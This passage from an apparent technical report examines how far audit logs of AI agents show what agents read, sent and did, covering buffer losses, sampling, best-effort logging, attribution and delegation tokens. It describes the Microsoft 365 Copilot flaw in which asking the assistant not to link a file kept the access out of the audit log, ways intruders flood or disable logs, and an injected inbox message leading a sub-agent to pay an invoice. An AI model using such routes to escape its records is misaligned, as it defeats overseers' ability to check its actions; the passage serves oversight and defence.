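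The name "audit log" can also mislead. Anthropic's *Access audit logs* lists the events in the log that Enterprise customers can export, such as sign-ins, new conversations, uploaded files and changes to projects. The list has no event for a tool call, so anyone who wants to know which files Claude Cowork opened has to use the Compliance API or a separate stream of monitoring events. Anthropic's *Making Claude Cowork ready for enterprise* says that this stream includes files read or modified, and whether each action was approved by a person or automatically.

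In July 2026, OpenAI still stated on its help page that Atlas, its web browser with a built-in agent, "does not emit Compliance API logs" and doesn't connect to the systems companies use for security monitoring and legal searches. If Dana's company relied on those logs and she had used Atlas for her letter, the logs would contain no record of the agent's work.

### Buffers, disks and delivery

Even a well-instrumented system can lose log entries after generating them. The audit system of Linux, the operating system on most servers, can lose them in several ways. When a program does something that an audit rule covers, the kernel, the core of the operating system, places a record in a queue. A separate program, the audit daemon, collects the record and writes it to disk. The queue holds 64 records by default, according to the manual page *auditctl(8)*. An agent's script that quickly opens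 thousands of files can fill it.

The kernel counts the records it discards when the queue overflows. A reviewer who finds a count of 300 knows that 300 records are missing, but not what they contained. An administrator can reset the count to zero. Some omissions are deliberate. The permission filter for watching files ignores individual read and write operations, because they "would overwhelm the logs", and relies instead on the permission that a program requests when it opens the file.

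Records can also be lost in storage. According to the Arch Linux manual, the daemon by default writes records in batches and doesn't wait for each one to reach the disk, so a sudden power failure can lose the latest ones. ManKier's *auditd.conf* lists choices for when disk space runs low, including ignoring the problem, deleting the oldest logs, and halting the machine. If a company chooses to delete the oldest logs, a burst of harmless activity can erase the evidence of an earlier intrusion.

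Cloud services can also lose log records during delivery. Amazon's storage service S3 can log the requests that reach a customer's files, and AWS's *Logging requests with server access logging* describes the delivery of these logs as "best-effort". Most entries arrive within a few hours, but an entry may arrive much later, twice or not at all. Amazon says that losses are rare and that it doesn't intend the log as "a complete accounting of all requests". A customer's usage report for billing may reveal a gap, because it can include requests that the log lacks. AWS's *Logging options for Amazon S3* recommends a different service, CloudTrail, for logging actions on stored files.

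If an analyst at Dana's company searched such a log at 09:30 for the session that ended at 09:07, an empty result would mean very little, because the records might not have arrived yet. Some requests may also go unlogged in the first hour after a company switches this logging on.

### Sampling, cost and expiry

Many losses come from budget decisions. Dynatrace, which sells log management software, commissioned a survey of 450 senior leaders at firms with annual revenue of at least US$750 million. In *The State of Log Management 2026* (2026), nearly half of the organisations reported discarding logs or never collecting them, and those organisations excluded an average of 86 per cent of their log data. One of the report's headline findings applies the 86 per cent to organisations in general, not just to this group. Respondents also said that AI workloads had increased their log volume by 93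 per cent in a year.

Dynatrace has an interest in these findings, because it presents its own kind of product as the remedy. The answers are estimates by managers, and "log data" includes repetitive technical messages that no investigator would need. The survey has no figure for how much of the excluded data was audit entries. Some of that data may still exist, since "excluded" covers data that a company stores but doesn't analyse. The survey is therefore weak evidence about the coverage of audit logs, though it is decent evidence that large firms drop logs on purpose to save money. Help Net Security's *Companies are discarding the logs they need to catch a breach* adds that the teams deciding what to delete have to meet spending targets, and are often not the teams that investigate intrusions.

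Sampling, or keeping only a fraction of the entries, can harm an audit out of proportion to the share of entries lost. Suppose Dana's company keeps a random tenth of all entries. Checking the rule on outside email requires two entries, one for the approval and one for the sending, and the chance that both survive is one in a hundred. The chance that all five entries from her session survive is one in 100,000. If the company instead kept every entry from a random tenth of sessions, it would store about as much data, and one session in ten would be complete. That would suit a study of how agents usually behave but would still be a poor basis for investigating a particular complaint.

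Audit logs can also be incomplete because exports leave out older records. Anthropic's audit log export covers the past 180 days, so an export made on 1 October would not include a record of a file uploaded in March. Unless the company had saved earlier exports, by choice or because a law required it, a reviewer could easily mistake the earliest record in the export for the start of the activity.

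### Best-effort and fail-closed logging

When a system can't write an audit entry, it can let the action go ahead (best-effort logging) or block the action until its record exists (fail-closed logging).

The sample logger in ai-tool-guard's documentation tries to append each decision to a file, and if that fails, it prints an error message and carries on. A comment in the code gives the reason: "Audit failures must never crash the application." If the disk filled up at 09:00, the logger would lose the payroll denial and the read of customer records, and Dana wouldn't notice. The documentation's compliance checklist requires every tool call to be logged. It counts this requirement as met because the library reports every decision to the logger, even though the logger may fail to save it. The sample code for searching the log also skips damaged lines without a warning, so the results would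 omit an entry that a crash cut in half.

On Linux, the administrator chooses what happens when the kernel can't record an event. Setting 0 tells the kernel to "skip logging the record and continue", according to *audit_set_failure(3)*. Setting 1, the default, sends a message to the kernel's own log. Setting 2 causes a panic, which stops the machine. *auditctl(8)* says that secure environments will probably want setting 2. But Steve Grubb explains in *What constitutes -f failure?*, a thread on the Linux audit mailing list, that the setting applies only to the kernel, and that the audit daemon's own configuration determines what happens when the disk is full.

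Even a panic isn't strictly fail-closed logging, because Linux writes its record of an operation when the operation ends. A program may already have opened a file by the time the kernel fails to log the event, so the panic only limits what the program can do next. A gateway can be stricter because it handles the request before the operation starts.

The argument for best-effort logging is that it keeps systems available when logging fails. A hospital that stopped its systems whenever an audit disk filled up could harm patients. An attacker could also shut down a service that uses fail-closed logging by generating events faster than the log can record them. And for most actions, such as an agent's search of a public website, losing an entry does little harm.

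An intruder can create the conditions under which best-effort logging fails. They can flood the log so that it drops the record of their actions, while the service appears to run normally. Tenable's *8.1.1.2 Disable System on Audit Log Full*, a rule for checking server settings, recommends halting a machine when its audit log is full, on the ground that in high-security settings the need to detect unauthorised access outweighs availability. Another argument for halting is that people repair a stopped service within the hour, whereas a gap in a log can go unnoticed for months.

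An agent's gateway can apply different logging rules to different actions. Dana's company could let searches proceed without a record but require one for reading customer data or sending email. The gateway would write one entry before it released an email and another when the mail service replied. If the second write failed, the first would still show that the email might have gone out. Dana's letter would be delayed if the log were down, but that seems reasonable for an action that can't be undone. The guarantee of a record would still cover only calls that pass through the gateway.

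### "No record, so it did not happen"

Suppose payroll figures have leaked, and a reviewer searches the log for signs that Dana's agent read the payroll sheet. The search finds nothing, and the reviewer concludes that the agent never read it. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. If the agent had read the sheet, the system would have generated a record.
2. The record would have reached storage and survived until the search.
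3. The search would have found the record, and the reviewer would have recognised it.
4. The search found nothing.

The conclusion follows if all four premises are true, but usually only the fourth is certain. In Dana's session the first is false, because the agent received part of the sheet through a search, and the log entry for that search might not name the file. Whether the second is true depends on the buffers, budgets and deadlines described above. The third is false if the reviewer searches under Dana's name but the service recorded the access under the agent's account.

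A missing record can't prove that nothing happened, because the system may not have recorded the event, the record may have been lost, or the reviewer may have failed to find it. The absence can still make the event less likely. If an event has a 95 per cent chance of being recorded, the record has a 98 per cent chance of surviving, and the reviewer has a 90 per cent chance of finding a surviving record, then the chance that the reviewer finds a record of the event is the product of the three, about 84 per cent.

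Suppose the agent read the sheet in 100 of 1,000 sessions like Dana's, and the log captures 95 per cent of those reads. The log then has records for 95 of the 100 sessions and misses five. The other 900 sessions have no record because the agent did not read the sheet. Among the 905 sessions without a record, the agent therefore read the sheet in five, or 0.55 per cent.

In general, let p be the probability of the access before anyone searches the log, and c the capture rate. If the log never contains false entries, then

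probability of access, given no record = p(1 − c) ÷ (p(1 − c) + 1 − p)

If a log captures a fraction c of accesses, a missing record multiplies the odds that an access happened by 1 − c. A capture rate of 95 per cent divides the odds by 20, and a rate of 50 per cent only halves them.

| Probability before the search | After, if c = 95% | After, if c = 50% | After, if c = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.05% | 0.5% | 1% |
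| 10% | 0.55% | 5.3% | 10% |
| 50% | 4.8% | 33% | 50% |
| 90% | 31% | 82% | 90% |

The last column applies when the log never captures the conduct in question, so the search tells the reviewer nothing. The bottom row applies when other evidence is strong. If Dana's letter had quoted a colleague's exact salary, the reviewer would have good reason to start with a suspicion of 90 per cent or more. Even with a good log, a missing entry would then leave a substantial chance that the agent had read the sheet and the log had missed it. If a company really kept a random 14 per cent of its audit entries, a missing record would lower a suspicion of 10 per cent only to 8.7 per cent.

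Repeated conduct is less likely to go entirely unrecorded if each entry is lost independently. If the agent had read the sheet ten times and the log had a 50 per cent chance of capturing each read, the chance of finding no record would be about one in 1,000. But entries are often lost together. If nobody had instrumented the tool, or someone had switched the log off for the week, all ten entries would be missing for the same reason. Their absence would then be no stronger evidence that the agent hadn't read the sheet than the absence of a single entry.

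### When losses depend on the conduct

The formula works only with the capture rate for the conduct under investigation, but a company is more likely to know its average rate across all actions. Suppose that 95 per cent of an agent's actions are database queries, which the log always captures, and 5 per cent are file reads inside shell scripts, which it never captures. The average capture rate is then 95 per cent. If a reviewer used that average when the log had no record of a suspected file read inside a script, they would lower the probability that it happened from 10 per cent to 0.55 per cent. The probability should stay at 10 per cent, because the log would have no record of the read either way.

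An agent's actions can affect which records are lost, even when nobody intends to hide anything. An agent that copies a whole directory generates more events than one that opens a single file, so it is more likely to overflow the queue. Sometimes an attacker avoids being recorded deliberately, by picking a route that the log doesn't cover or, as in the Copilot Studio scenario, by switching the log off first.

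Missing records can increase suspicion when an intruder could have switched off the log. A log with no entries at all between two and four in the morning is different from one that runs normally but lacks a single entry. Suppose that an intruder would switch off the log half the time, that ordinary faults cause such a gap on 2 per cent of nights, and that the probability of an intrusion that night was 10 per cent before the gap was found. The gap raises that probability to about 74 per cent. These numbers are invented, but a gap makes an intrusion more probable whenever gaps are more likely on nights with an intrusion than on nights without one.

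A company can make gaps in a log easier to see. If the harness ends each session with an entry stating how many tool calls it made, a log with four calls and a closing count of five is visibly incomplete. Nian and colleagues similarly suggest explicitly marking the start and end of each phase of a run, because their measure doesn't distinguish a phase that never occurred from one that nobody recorded. They regard this as an open problem. Neither method helps with an action that the harness doesn't register, such as a file read inside a script.

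For those actions, the company has to run tests like Datadog's, performing the action itself by each route an agent could take and checking for the log entry. To be 95 per cent confident that a log captures at least 95 per cent of payroll reads through a shell script, it would need about 59 such reads in a row without a miss. The result applies only to that route and that version of the software, and it can become outdated quickly, as when Copilot Studio entries failed again within weeks of the fix. To judge OpenAI's statement about patient records, an outsider would likewise need the capture rate for file reads on the Medicare portal, because an average over the billions of runs in OpenAI's review would not show it.

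## Whether a log can show who saw what

A capture rate for payroll reads means little until the reviewer decides what counts as a read. "Dana's agent saw the payroll sheet" could mean that the agent had permission to read the sheet, that it requested the sheet, that text from it entered the agent's context, that the agent used this text in something it wrote, or that a person then read what the agent wrote. Each claim needs different evidence, and no ordinary log entry can prove the last two.

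### Five meanings of "saw"

| Meaning | Closest record | What the record establishes |
|---|---|---|
| The agent had permission to read the item | The access rules in force at the time | The agent could have read it |
| The agent requested the item | The gateway's decision record, or the tool call in the harness log | The agent tried to get it |
| The agent received the item in its context | A saved copy of the context, or the provider's copy of the request | Which text the model had before it |
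| The agent used the item in an output | None directly; a reviewer can compare the output with the item | Sometimes strong evidence, if the output repeats a detail from no other source |
| A person read the output | None directly; some systems record delivery, display or copying | The person had the chance to read it |

A company can establish who had permission on a past date only if it kept the old rules and group memberships. An agent can also have different permissions from the person using it. ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails* describes a fault that came to light in January 2026. Microsoft's assistant Copilot was summarising emails in users' Drafts and Sent Items folders despite a "confidential" label that should have blocked it. Microsoft replied that nobody had gained access to information they weren't already authorised to see. That can be true, since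 the users had written the emails themselves, but the text still reached a model that their company's policy excluded, and a check of the users' permissions alone would not have revealed this.

Receipt is the easiest of the five to prove if the harness saves the context as the model received it. A log of tool results is slightly weaker evidence. If a database returns 40 rows and the harness cuts results off after 25, the tool log will contain 15 rows that the model never received.

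It is much harder to establish whether the model used the payroll snippet. If Dana's email had quoted a colleague's exact salary, and that figure appeared only in the snippet, a reviewer could be confident about where it came from. If the email had offered the customer a smaller discount than usual, the commission rates in the snippet might or might not have influenced the offer. The company could run the same model several times on the saved context, with and without the snippet, and compare the emails. A consistent difference would show that the snippet tends to change the output, but it wouldn't prove that it did so at 09:03 that day.

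Logs can show that the mail service delivered the email and that Lee pressed the button on an approval screen, but Lee may have only skimmed the text. Microsoft records an event when a user copies or exports text that Copilot generated. This is good evidence that the user handled the text, but people also read answers without copying them.

Proving one meaning in the table doesn't always prove the ones before it. For example, Dana's agent received payroll text from a sheet that it had no permission to open and had not yet asked for by name.

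### Why reads are harder to log than changes

Agents read far more than they change. Dana's agent read 40 customer rows and three snippets to send one email, and a coding agent may open hundreds of files to change one line. Microsoft's *Configure DSPM for AI Activity Explorer and Observability* argues that AI needs separate monitoring because it generates a high volume of data access that traditional audit logs alone don't reveal. Microsoft sells the monitoring product, but its claim about volume is easy to believe.

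A change also leaves evidence outside the log. If the agent alters the payroll sheet, the sheet no longer matches last night's backup, and somebody in the finance department may notice a wrong figure. Reading the sheet doesn't change its contents, so if the log entry for a read is missing, nobody can detect the read by comparing copies.

The text may also come from somewhere other than the file. A company search tool usually works from an index, which holds text from many files in a form that is quick to search. Suppose an indexing program opens the payroll sheet at 02:10 under its own account, and the file server logs that access. When the agent searches at 09:00, it gets its snippet from the index, so the file server has nothing to log. A cache, which is a temporary copy that saves time on repeated requests, can also keep every reader after the first out of the file server's log.

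The agent's context can also act as a cache. If Dana had asked about a colleague's pay at 09:10, the model could have answered from the snippet already in its context, without making a tool call. Only the transcript would then have shown the disclosure.

A company also has to decide what to record as a read. A search tool may compare a query with thousands of passages to return three snippets, and a log of every comparison would be useless to a reviewer. It makes more sense to record the returned passages that the harness places in the context, since those are the ones the model can repeat.

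### Mailbox reads and the Storm-0558 intrusion

A 2023 breach shows how useful a log of reads can be. In May and June, a group linked to China, known as Storm-0558, broke into mailboxes on Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service. IT Brew's *Microsoft email intrusion should never have happened* (2024) reports that the intruders reached the inboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people. They took about 60,000 emails from the US State Department alone, according to CIO Dive. Copying an email doesn't remove it from the mailbox, so the owners had no missing messages to notice.

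The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) is the US government's account of the intrusion. ISACA's *Unlocking Lessons Learned From the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* summarises how the State Department detected it. The department noticed suspicious email activity on 15 June 2023, and the next day one of its own detection rules, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", set off alarms. The rule analysed MailItemsAccessed events, which record access to messages in a mailbox.

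Only some customers had these events. An organisation without them could have written the same rule, but it would have had nothing to examine and would never have fired. The State Department needed both the events and someone who had thought to write a rule for them, and even then the alarm came after weeks of intrusions. The Board's broader criticism was of Microsoft's security, and *US Cyber Safety Review Board on the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Hack* (Schneier on Security, 2024) quotes its finding that the intrusion was preventable.

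A mailbox event of this kind is evidence that a program obtained a message. It does not show whether anyone in the group read a particular email, and the victims had to assume that they did. With an agent, there is one more step. If Dana's agent searched her inbox, the mail service could record which messages the harness fetched, but the harness might pass only some of them to the model.

### The Microsoft 365 Copilot flaw

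Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant in Microsoft's office software that answers questions from a user's files, emails and chats. When it summarises a file, the audit log should record the interaction and name the file. In July 2025, Zack Korman, chief technology officer of the security firm Pistachio, found that he could keep the file out of the log by asking Copilot not to link to it.

In Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, Korman says he was trying to generate log entries to test a feature his company was developing when he noticed that some accesses were missing. He then found a way to cause the omission on purpose. Copilot would summarise the file as usual, but the log wouldn't show that it had accessed it. This also worked on files he had not previously opened through Copilot.

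Accounts differ on what remained in the log. Korman calls the log "empty", and Petri's *Microsoft Fixes Critical Copilot Flaw Allowing Audit Log Evasion* reports that Copilot created no entry. heise online's *AI assistant* describes an empty entry, and Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* describes a record without the file's name. If a record did remain, a reviewer would have found a Copilot conversation from the right time by searching for the user, but nothing by searching for the file. With no files attached, the conversation would have looked harmless, since a user who asked Copilot for a synonym could leave the same record.

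| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 2024 | Michael Bargury of the security firm Zenity presents the problem at the Black Hat conference; according to Korman, he had also disclosed it to Microsoft |
| 4 July 2025 | Korman finds the omission and reports it to Microsoft |
| 7 July | Microsoft changes the status of his report to "reproducing" |
| 10 July | Korman finds that Copilot already behaves differently |
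| 2 August | Microsoft tells him that a full fix will come on 17 August and that he may publish the next day |
| 14 August | Microsoft tells him that it has no plans to disclose the problem |
| 17 August | Microsoft completes the fix |
| 19 August | Korman's article appears |

Microsoft rated the flaw "important", one level below "critical", and did not give it a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. It first told Korman that it issues CVEs when customers have to take action to stay protected, whereas this fix would reach Copilot automatically. Korman objected that this was not Microsoft's policy, and heise online notes that in 2024 the company committed to issuing CVEs for critical cloud flaws even if customers had nothing to do. Microsoft then told him that the flaw didn't qualify because it was only "important", which was the first he had heard of any rating.

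Korman accepts that the second reason fits Microsoft's policy, though he disagrees with the policy. Microsoft's later practice is consistent with that policy. In June 2026 the company issued a CVE, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), for another Copilot flaw, which OECD's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026) describes as critical.

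Both reasons concern the CVE, and Korman reports no separate reason for not notifying customers. Microsoft could repair the software without their help, but a repair doesn't restore entries missing from earlier months. Suppose a company had cleared an employee of leaking a file in May 2025 because the log showed no access. If it knew about the flaw, it would have good reason to reopen the case. Keeping quiet may protect customers while a flaw can still be exploited, but that reason no longer applies after the fix. Korman also recalls that the US government had criticised Microsoft for charging extra for audit logs, and that a senator had called them an essential security feature.

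It is unclear how often the omission happened. Microsoft's rating and fix support the claim that the flaw existed. Only Korman's word supports the claim that it also occurred by chance, because Copilot had shortened the chat history he would have used as proof. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218* cites only his article, and OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* mentions no specific case of harm. The lack of a reported case is weak evidence that no harm occurred, because a company would normally look for misuse in the same log that was incomplete.

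The published explanations of the cause are inference, and Microsoft has not confirmed them in any of these accounts. Briefly's *Microsoft mum about M365 Copilot on-demand security bypass*, a summary of a report in *The Register*, points out that Copilot uses a semantic index, which finds text by its meaning. It suggests that an access check may not have run when the answer contained no file link. If so, reading the text did not create a log entry unless Copilot also prepared a link. It's also possible that the software compiled the list of files from the references in the finished answer. Neither explanation means that users could read forbidden files. Korman's complaint was about the record, and Microsoft 365 for IT Pros notes that Copilot can reach only information available to the signed-in user.

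After the fix, Microsoft 365 for IT Pros asked Copilot to find a document and summarise it without a link or reference. This time the audit record listed the files Copilot had reviewed. The test used wording similar to Korman's trick, so it is decent evidence that the trick no longer worked. It is weaker evidence about the accidental omissions, because nobody has published what triggered them.

### Microsoft's audit record, field by field

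According to Microsoft's reference page for Copilot audit logs, a record typically covers one prompt and its response. The AccessedResources field lists the files, emails and other items that Copilot accessed. Each listed item has Action, Status and PolicyDetails properties, while Messages is a separate field.

| Field | What it contains | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| AccessedResources | Each item's identifier, name, location, type and sensitivity label | Which passages, rows or pages Copilot retrieved |
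| Action | The kind of access, such as read, create or modify | Whether "read" covered the whole file or one snippet |
| Status | Whether the action succeeded or failed | How much text came back |
| PolicyDetails | The policy and rules that blocked or restricted access | Whether the same text arrived by another route |
| Messages | An identifier for each prompt and response, and a flag for attempts to make the model ignore its rules | The text of the prompt and the response |

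A complete record of this kind would contain more than a list of opened files. It can show that Copilot read one item and that a policy blocked its request for another, and it can flag an item that contained a hidden instruction to the model. But the listed properties do not include the item's version number. If the finance department updates the payroll sheet every Friday, a reviewer who follows the link a month later may find figures that Copilot never received.

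Microsoft also defines AccessedResources in two different ways. Its reference page defines the field as all resources that Copilot "accessed", while its *Copilot interaction events overview* defines it as the files that Copilot "used" to respond. Under the second definition, Copilot could open ten files, base its answer on one and list only that one. The file that Microsoft 365 for IT Pros asked about appeared along with others that Copilot had reviewed, which fits the first definition better.

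Microsoft's overview includes a sample record from December 2023, in which a user asked Copilot something in Word while a document called AboutElephants was open. The record's AccessedResources field is empty, and the document appears only under Contexts, a field for where the user was working. A reviewer who searched only AccessedResources for AboutElephants would miss the interaction. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Better Copilot Audit Records and Copilot Chat Appears in Classic Outlook* (2024) reports that Microsoft began to fill in AccessedResources for questions about meetings and videos in spring 2024, so current records from Word may look different.

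A reviewer has to look outside the audit record to find what the user and Copilot wrote to each other. Microsoft states that, for agents that companies build in Copilot Studio, the audit log holds only an identifier for the conversation, and that a separate tool "attempts to retrieve" the text. Some channels for using these agents are not logged at all. *Troubleshoot Missing AI Prompts in Purview Activity Explorer* (Bertram, 2026) explains that the record and the text travel by separate paths and can fail for different reasons, so a reviewer may find the user, the time and the files but no prompt.

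Microsoft documents several cases in which missing text is normal. Its monitoring tool displays no prompt or response for users whose mailboxes are outside Exchange Online, or for notes that Microsoft's meeting assistant, Facilitator, writes. For some other AI applications, the tool displays the text only if the company has chosen to capture content. A company can also set the text's retention period to zero days while keeping the audit records.

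Where the text survives, Microsoft offers an export interface that returns the prompt, the response and the resources that Copilot accessed. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros found the file list and the encoded response together in compliance records that Microsoft stores in the user's mailbox. The company using Copilot then has to control who reads this text. Redmond (2026) reports in *New Audit Events Capture User Access to Purview Solutions* that Microsoft has added events that track who opens its compliance tools.

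The conversation shows what the user asked and what Copilot answered, but not the passages Copilot had retrieved when it wrote the answer. Microsoft's descriptions of the audit record and the export interface don't mention those passages. An entry that links Dana to Copilot also doesn't always mean that she typed anything, because some interactions are automatic. In *Copilot Usage Data Isn’t Sufficiently Granular, but the aiInteractionHistory API Might Help*, Redmond counted 338 automatic interactions in a sample of 1,047.

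### Who saw the payroll sheet?

Suppose that a week after the customer letter, a colleague of Dana's complains that people seem to know her salary. The payroll sheet has 200 lines, one for each employee, and the snippet that the search returned at 09:00 contained three of them, including the colleague's. The company wants to know who saw the sheet that morning.

The file server's log lists every time a person or program opened the sheet, and its only entry is for the indexing program at 02:10. The agent's search left no entry because it used the index, and the request at 09:01 left none because the gateway stopped it before it reached the server. If the company's reporting software leaves out routine system accounts, as it might to keep reports short, the report will show that nobody saw the sheet. The gateway's denial seems to confirm this. Every entry in both logs is correct, but the model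 had three people's salaries in its context from 09:00 onwards.

| Meaning of "saw" | What happened with the payroll sheet | Where the company can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Had permission | The gateway's rule forbade the agent to open the sheet | The version of the rule in force that day |
| Requested | The agent asked for the sheet at 09:01 and the gateway refused | The gateway's decision record |
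| Received | Three lines entered the context at 09:00 | The saved context, or the search result in the harness log |
| Used | Unknown until someone compares the lines with the agent's outputs | The saved context, the email and the messages to Dana |
| Read by a person | Dana, Lee and the customer could have read whatever the agent wrote to them | The transcript, the approval record and the mail service's log |

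Whether any person learned the salary depends on the agent's outputs. If the figure appears in the email, the customer and Lee could have read it. If it appears only in a message to Dana, she is the most likely source of the rumour. If it appears in neither, the agent probably did not pass it on in this session, and the company should look at other sessions and at people who can open the sheet directly. If the harness had discarded the context, the company could not tell which salaries the model had received, although the email might still reveal one.

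The company could have avoided most of this work by having the search tool record what it returned. Each snippet's entry would need the source file and its version, the snippet's position in the file (for example, lines 12 to 14), the time and the session identifier. The entry would not contain anyone's salary, but a reviewer could look up the three lines to see what the search had returned, as long as the company kept old versions of the sheet. The harness would also have to confirm that it passed the snippet to the model.

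A record in Microsoft's format would fall between these two. If it worked as documented, it would probably list the payroll sheet once as a successful read and once as a failed one, with the policy that caused the failure. A search for the file's name would find the session. But the successful read would look the same whether Copilot had retrieved three lines or all 200. The company would therefore not know whether to warn three employees or the whole staff.

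## Whose action it was and when it happened

Suppose the customer complains about the email, and Dana's company looks up who sent it. The mail service has one entry, which gives the sender as "svc-agents" and the time as 09:07:18. "svc-agents" is a service account, which belongs to software instead of a person, and several of the company's agents use it. The time comes from the mail server's clock, which nobody has checked. So the company can't tell from this entry who sent the email or exactly when.

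### The attribution chain

The attribution chain is the series of people and programs that a request passes through before it takes effect. It starts with the principal, here Dana, who sets the task. The agent turns the task into steps and may start a sub-agent, another agent that handles part of the work. One of these agents calls a tool, which sends a request to the target service, such as the mail service. A reviewer traces the chain backward from the entry at the target service to the person.

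Nian and colleagues score attribution by the share of actions whose whole chain a reviewer can recover and by the average length of the recovered chains. The average can be high even when the share is zero. If every chain has five links and the log always keeps the four closest to the target service, the average is four links out of five, but a reviewer can't trace any action back to a person.

Surapani and colleagues use the term "attribution gap" for requests that carry valid credentials but that nobody can trace to a task a person authorised. They consider such a request more dangerous than one without valid credentials, because it passes every formal check. They cite a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, and the company Strata, in which only 28 per cent of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor in all their environments. They infer that,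 if the survey is representative, accountability is missing from about three-quarters of deployments. The figure doesn't support that, because an organisation that can trace actions in nine of its ten environments would be among the 72 per cent that could not do so in all of them.

### Where the chain breaks

Agents that share a service account appear in the audit log under one name, so the name doesn't identify which agent acted. Kubo's *We Couldn't Reconstruct What an AI Agent Did to Our Kubernetes API* (2026) is a vendor's first-hand account of this problem. Its staff ran agents on Kubernetes, a system for managing programs across many machines. They saw signs that an agent had changed something and checked the audit log. Several agent tasks had used the same service account or a reused token, so the log listed them all under the same name. The log also left out the content of the requests,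 so staff couldn't use the details of a change to work out which task had made it. Separate accounts would have helped only if Kubo had created them beforehand, because a new account doesn't relabel old entries.

Borrowed user tokens cause the opposite confusion. A token is data that a program presents to a service to show that it has permission. If Dana lets the agent use hers, the mail service logs her name whether she or the agent wrote the email. If the agent runs under her user account on her laptop and opens a file, the operating system records that Dana opened it. *Back to the Future*, a blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that this undermines non-repudiation, which means having evidence strong enough that a person can't credibly deny an action. The company could blame Dana for something the agent did without her knowledge, and a dishonest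 employee could claim that the agent did something she did herself.

When agents start other agents, the link between an action and what the user asked for can be lost even if every credential is valid. Surapani and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains text that asks for a payment. The agent passes this request to a finance sub-agent without mentioning that its own task was only to read, and the sub-agent makes the payment. The payment service can confirm which program called it, but cannot tell that the user only wanted a summary. A gateway may not fill this gap. Nian and colleagues note that the Aegis gateway's records identify the session and the calling agent, but not the full chain of delegation above it.

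An approval can also be recorded in a different system from the action. If Lee approves the email in the company's chat program, the chat history has Lee's name, but the gateway may receive only the word "approved" from the chat program's account. If the company deletes chats after 30 days, a reviewer who checks after that will find an approved email but no record of who approved it. The record needs to identify the text Lee saw, because the agent could have changed a sentence afterwards. A hash of the approved text, stored with the approval, would reveal the change. NIST warns that people who receive too many requests start to click "allow" by reflex, which weakens an approval as evidence.

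If the target belongs to another organisation, its staff may not know whose agent they are dealing with. Hugging Face disclosed the July 2026 break-in four days before OpenAI linked the incident to its own agents, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

### Four answers to "who sent the email?"

Each of these answers is defensible for the email to Dana's customer:

| Answer | Reason | Where the evidence is | Fields that would record it |
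|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | She set the task, and the agent acted on her authority | The transcript | Principal, with the identifier of her request |
| The agent | It wrote the text and requested the tool call | The harness log | Agent, version and session |
| Lee | The gateway would not have released the email without Lee's approval | The gateway or the chat program | Approver, time of approval and hash of the approved text |
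| The service account | The mail service accepted its credentials | The mail service's log | Account and identifier of the token |

The most useful answer depends on why someone is asking. An engineer who wants to stop further emails needs the service account. Disabling it works at once, but would also stop every other agent that uses it. A developer looking for a faulty instruction needs the agent's version and session. A manager who wants to know whether anyone broke a rule needs Dana's request and the text that Lee approved. If the log has only one field, called "user", its designer chose to record only one of the four answers, and a reviewer may not know which.

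Even together, the four fields don't show what caused the action. Nian and colleagues distinguish between who had permission to act and who caused the outcome, and they consider tracing the cause through several agents a largely unsolved problem. For example, one sub-agent might report that a customer is getting a special discount, and another the customer's name. If the main agent combines the two facts in an email to someone else, no single chain leads to the disclosure. The reviewer would need a map of what each agent passed to which others.

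### What a delegation token proves

A delegation token puts the names of both the user and the agent into the credential itself. Many systems build on OAuth, a standard for giving a program limited access on a person's behalf. Surapani and colleagues describe an extension called token exchange, which supports acting for a user across several services. In Dana's company it could work like this:

1. Dana logs in, and the company's authorisation server, which issues tokens, confirms who she is.
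2. The harness proves the agent's identity with the agent's own credential and asks for a token to act for Dana.
3. The server checks that Dana may delegate this kind of task. It issues a signed token that names Dana as the user and the letter-writing agent as the actor, permits reading customer records, and expires after ten minutes.
4. The agent presents the token to the database. The database checks the signature, the permission and the expiry time, and logs both names with the query.
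5. If the agent starts a sub-agent, it exchanges the token for a narrower one that adds the sub-agent's name and covers only one customer.

The database log would then show "letter-writing agent, for Dana" for the 09:02 read instead of a shared account. Because the server signed the token, a reviewer can conclude that the agent was authorized to read customer records on Dana's behalf at that time.

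The token doesn't show why the agent read them. The read could have had several causes, as could the denied request at 09:01. Surapani and colleagues distinguish proof that the holder of a key signed something, which existing methods provide reliably, from proof that a person intended a specific result. They argue that more cryptography can't prove intent, because a model's reasoning comes between the task a person approves and the action that follows, and this reasoning leaves no cryptographic record.

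Narrower permissions reduce the gap. An ordinary OAuth permission to send email doesn't specify a recipient or a task, so it would cover both a letter to the customer and a leak to a competitor. Another extension, Rich Authorization Requests, can describe a single transaction, such as one email to one address. The Human Delegation Provenance protocol records the person's authorisation at the start of a session and adds a signed entry each time one agent delegates to another. A reviewer can check the whole sequence with the issuer's public key.

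These methods are less developed for use between companies. In the 89 sources that Surapani and colleagues reviewed, the evidence for agents using OAuth came from within single organisations. A service at another company would also have to trust the server that issued the token and be able to interpret its description of the task.

Official guidance is at an early stage. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft concept paper from NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how to handle "on behalf of" delegation, bind an agent's identity to a person's, and tie an agent's actions back to human authorisation. They set no rules. The paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026) in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. The center has published a summary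 of the comments and still accepts feedback (NCCoE, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*). The proposed project would at first cover only agents inside an enterprise, so it would not help a public website identify an unknown visitor's agent.

### Recovering authorship from the text

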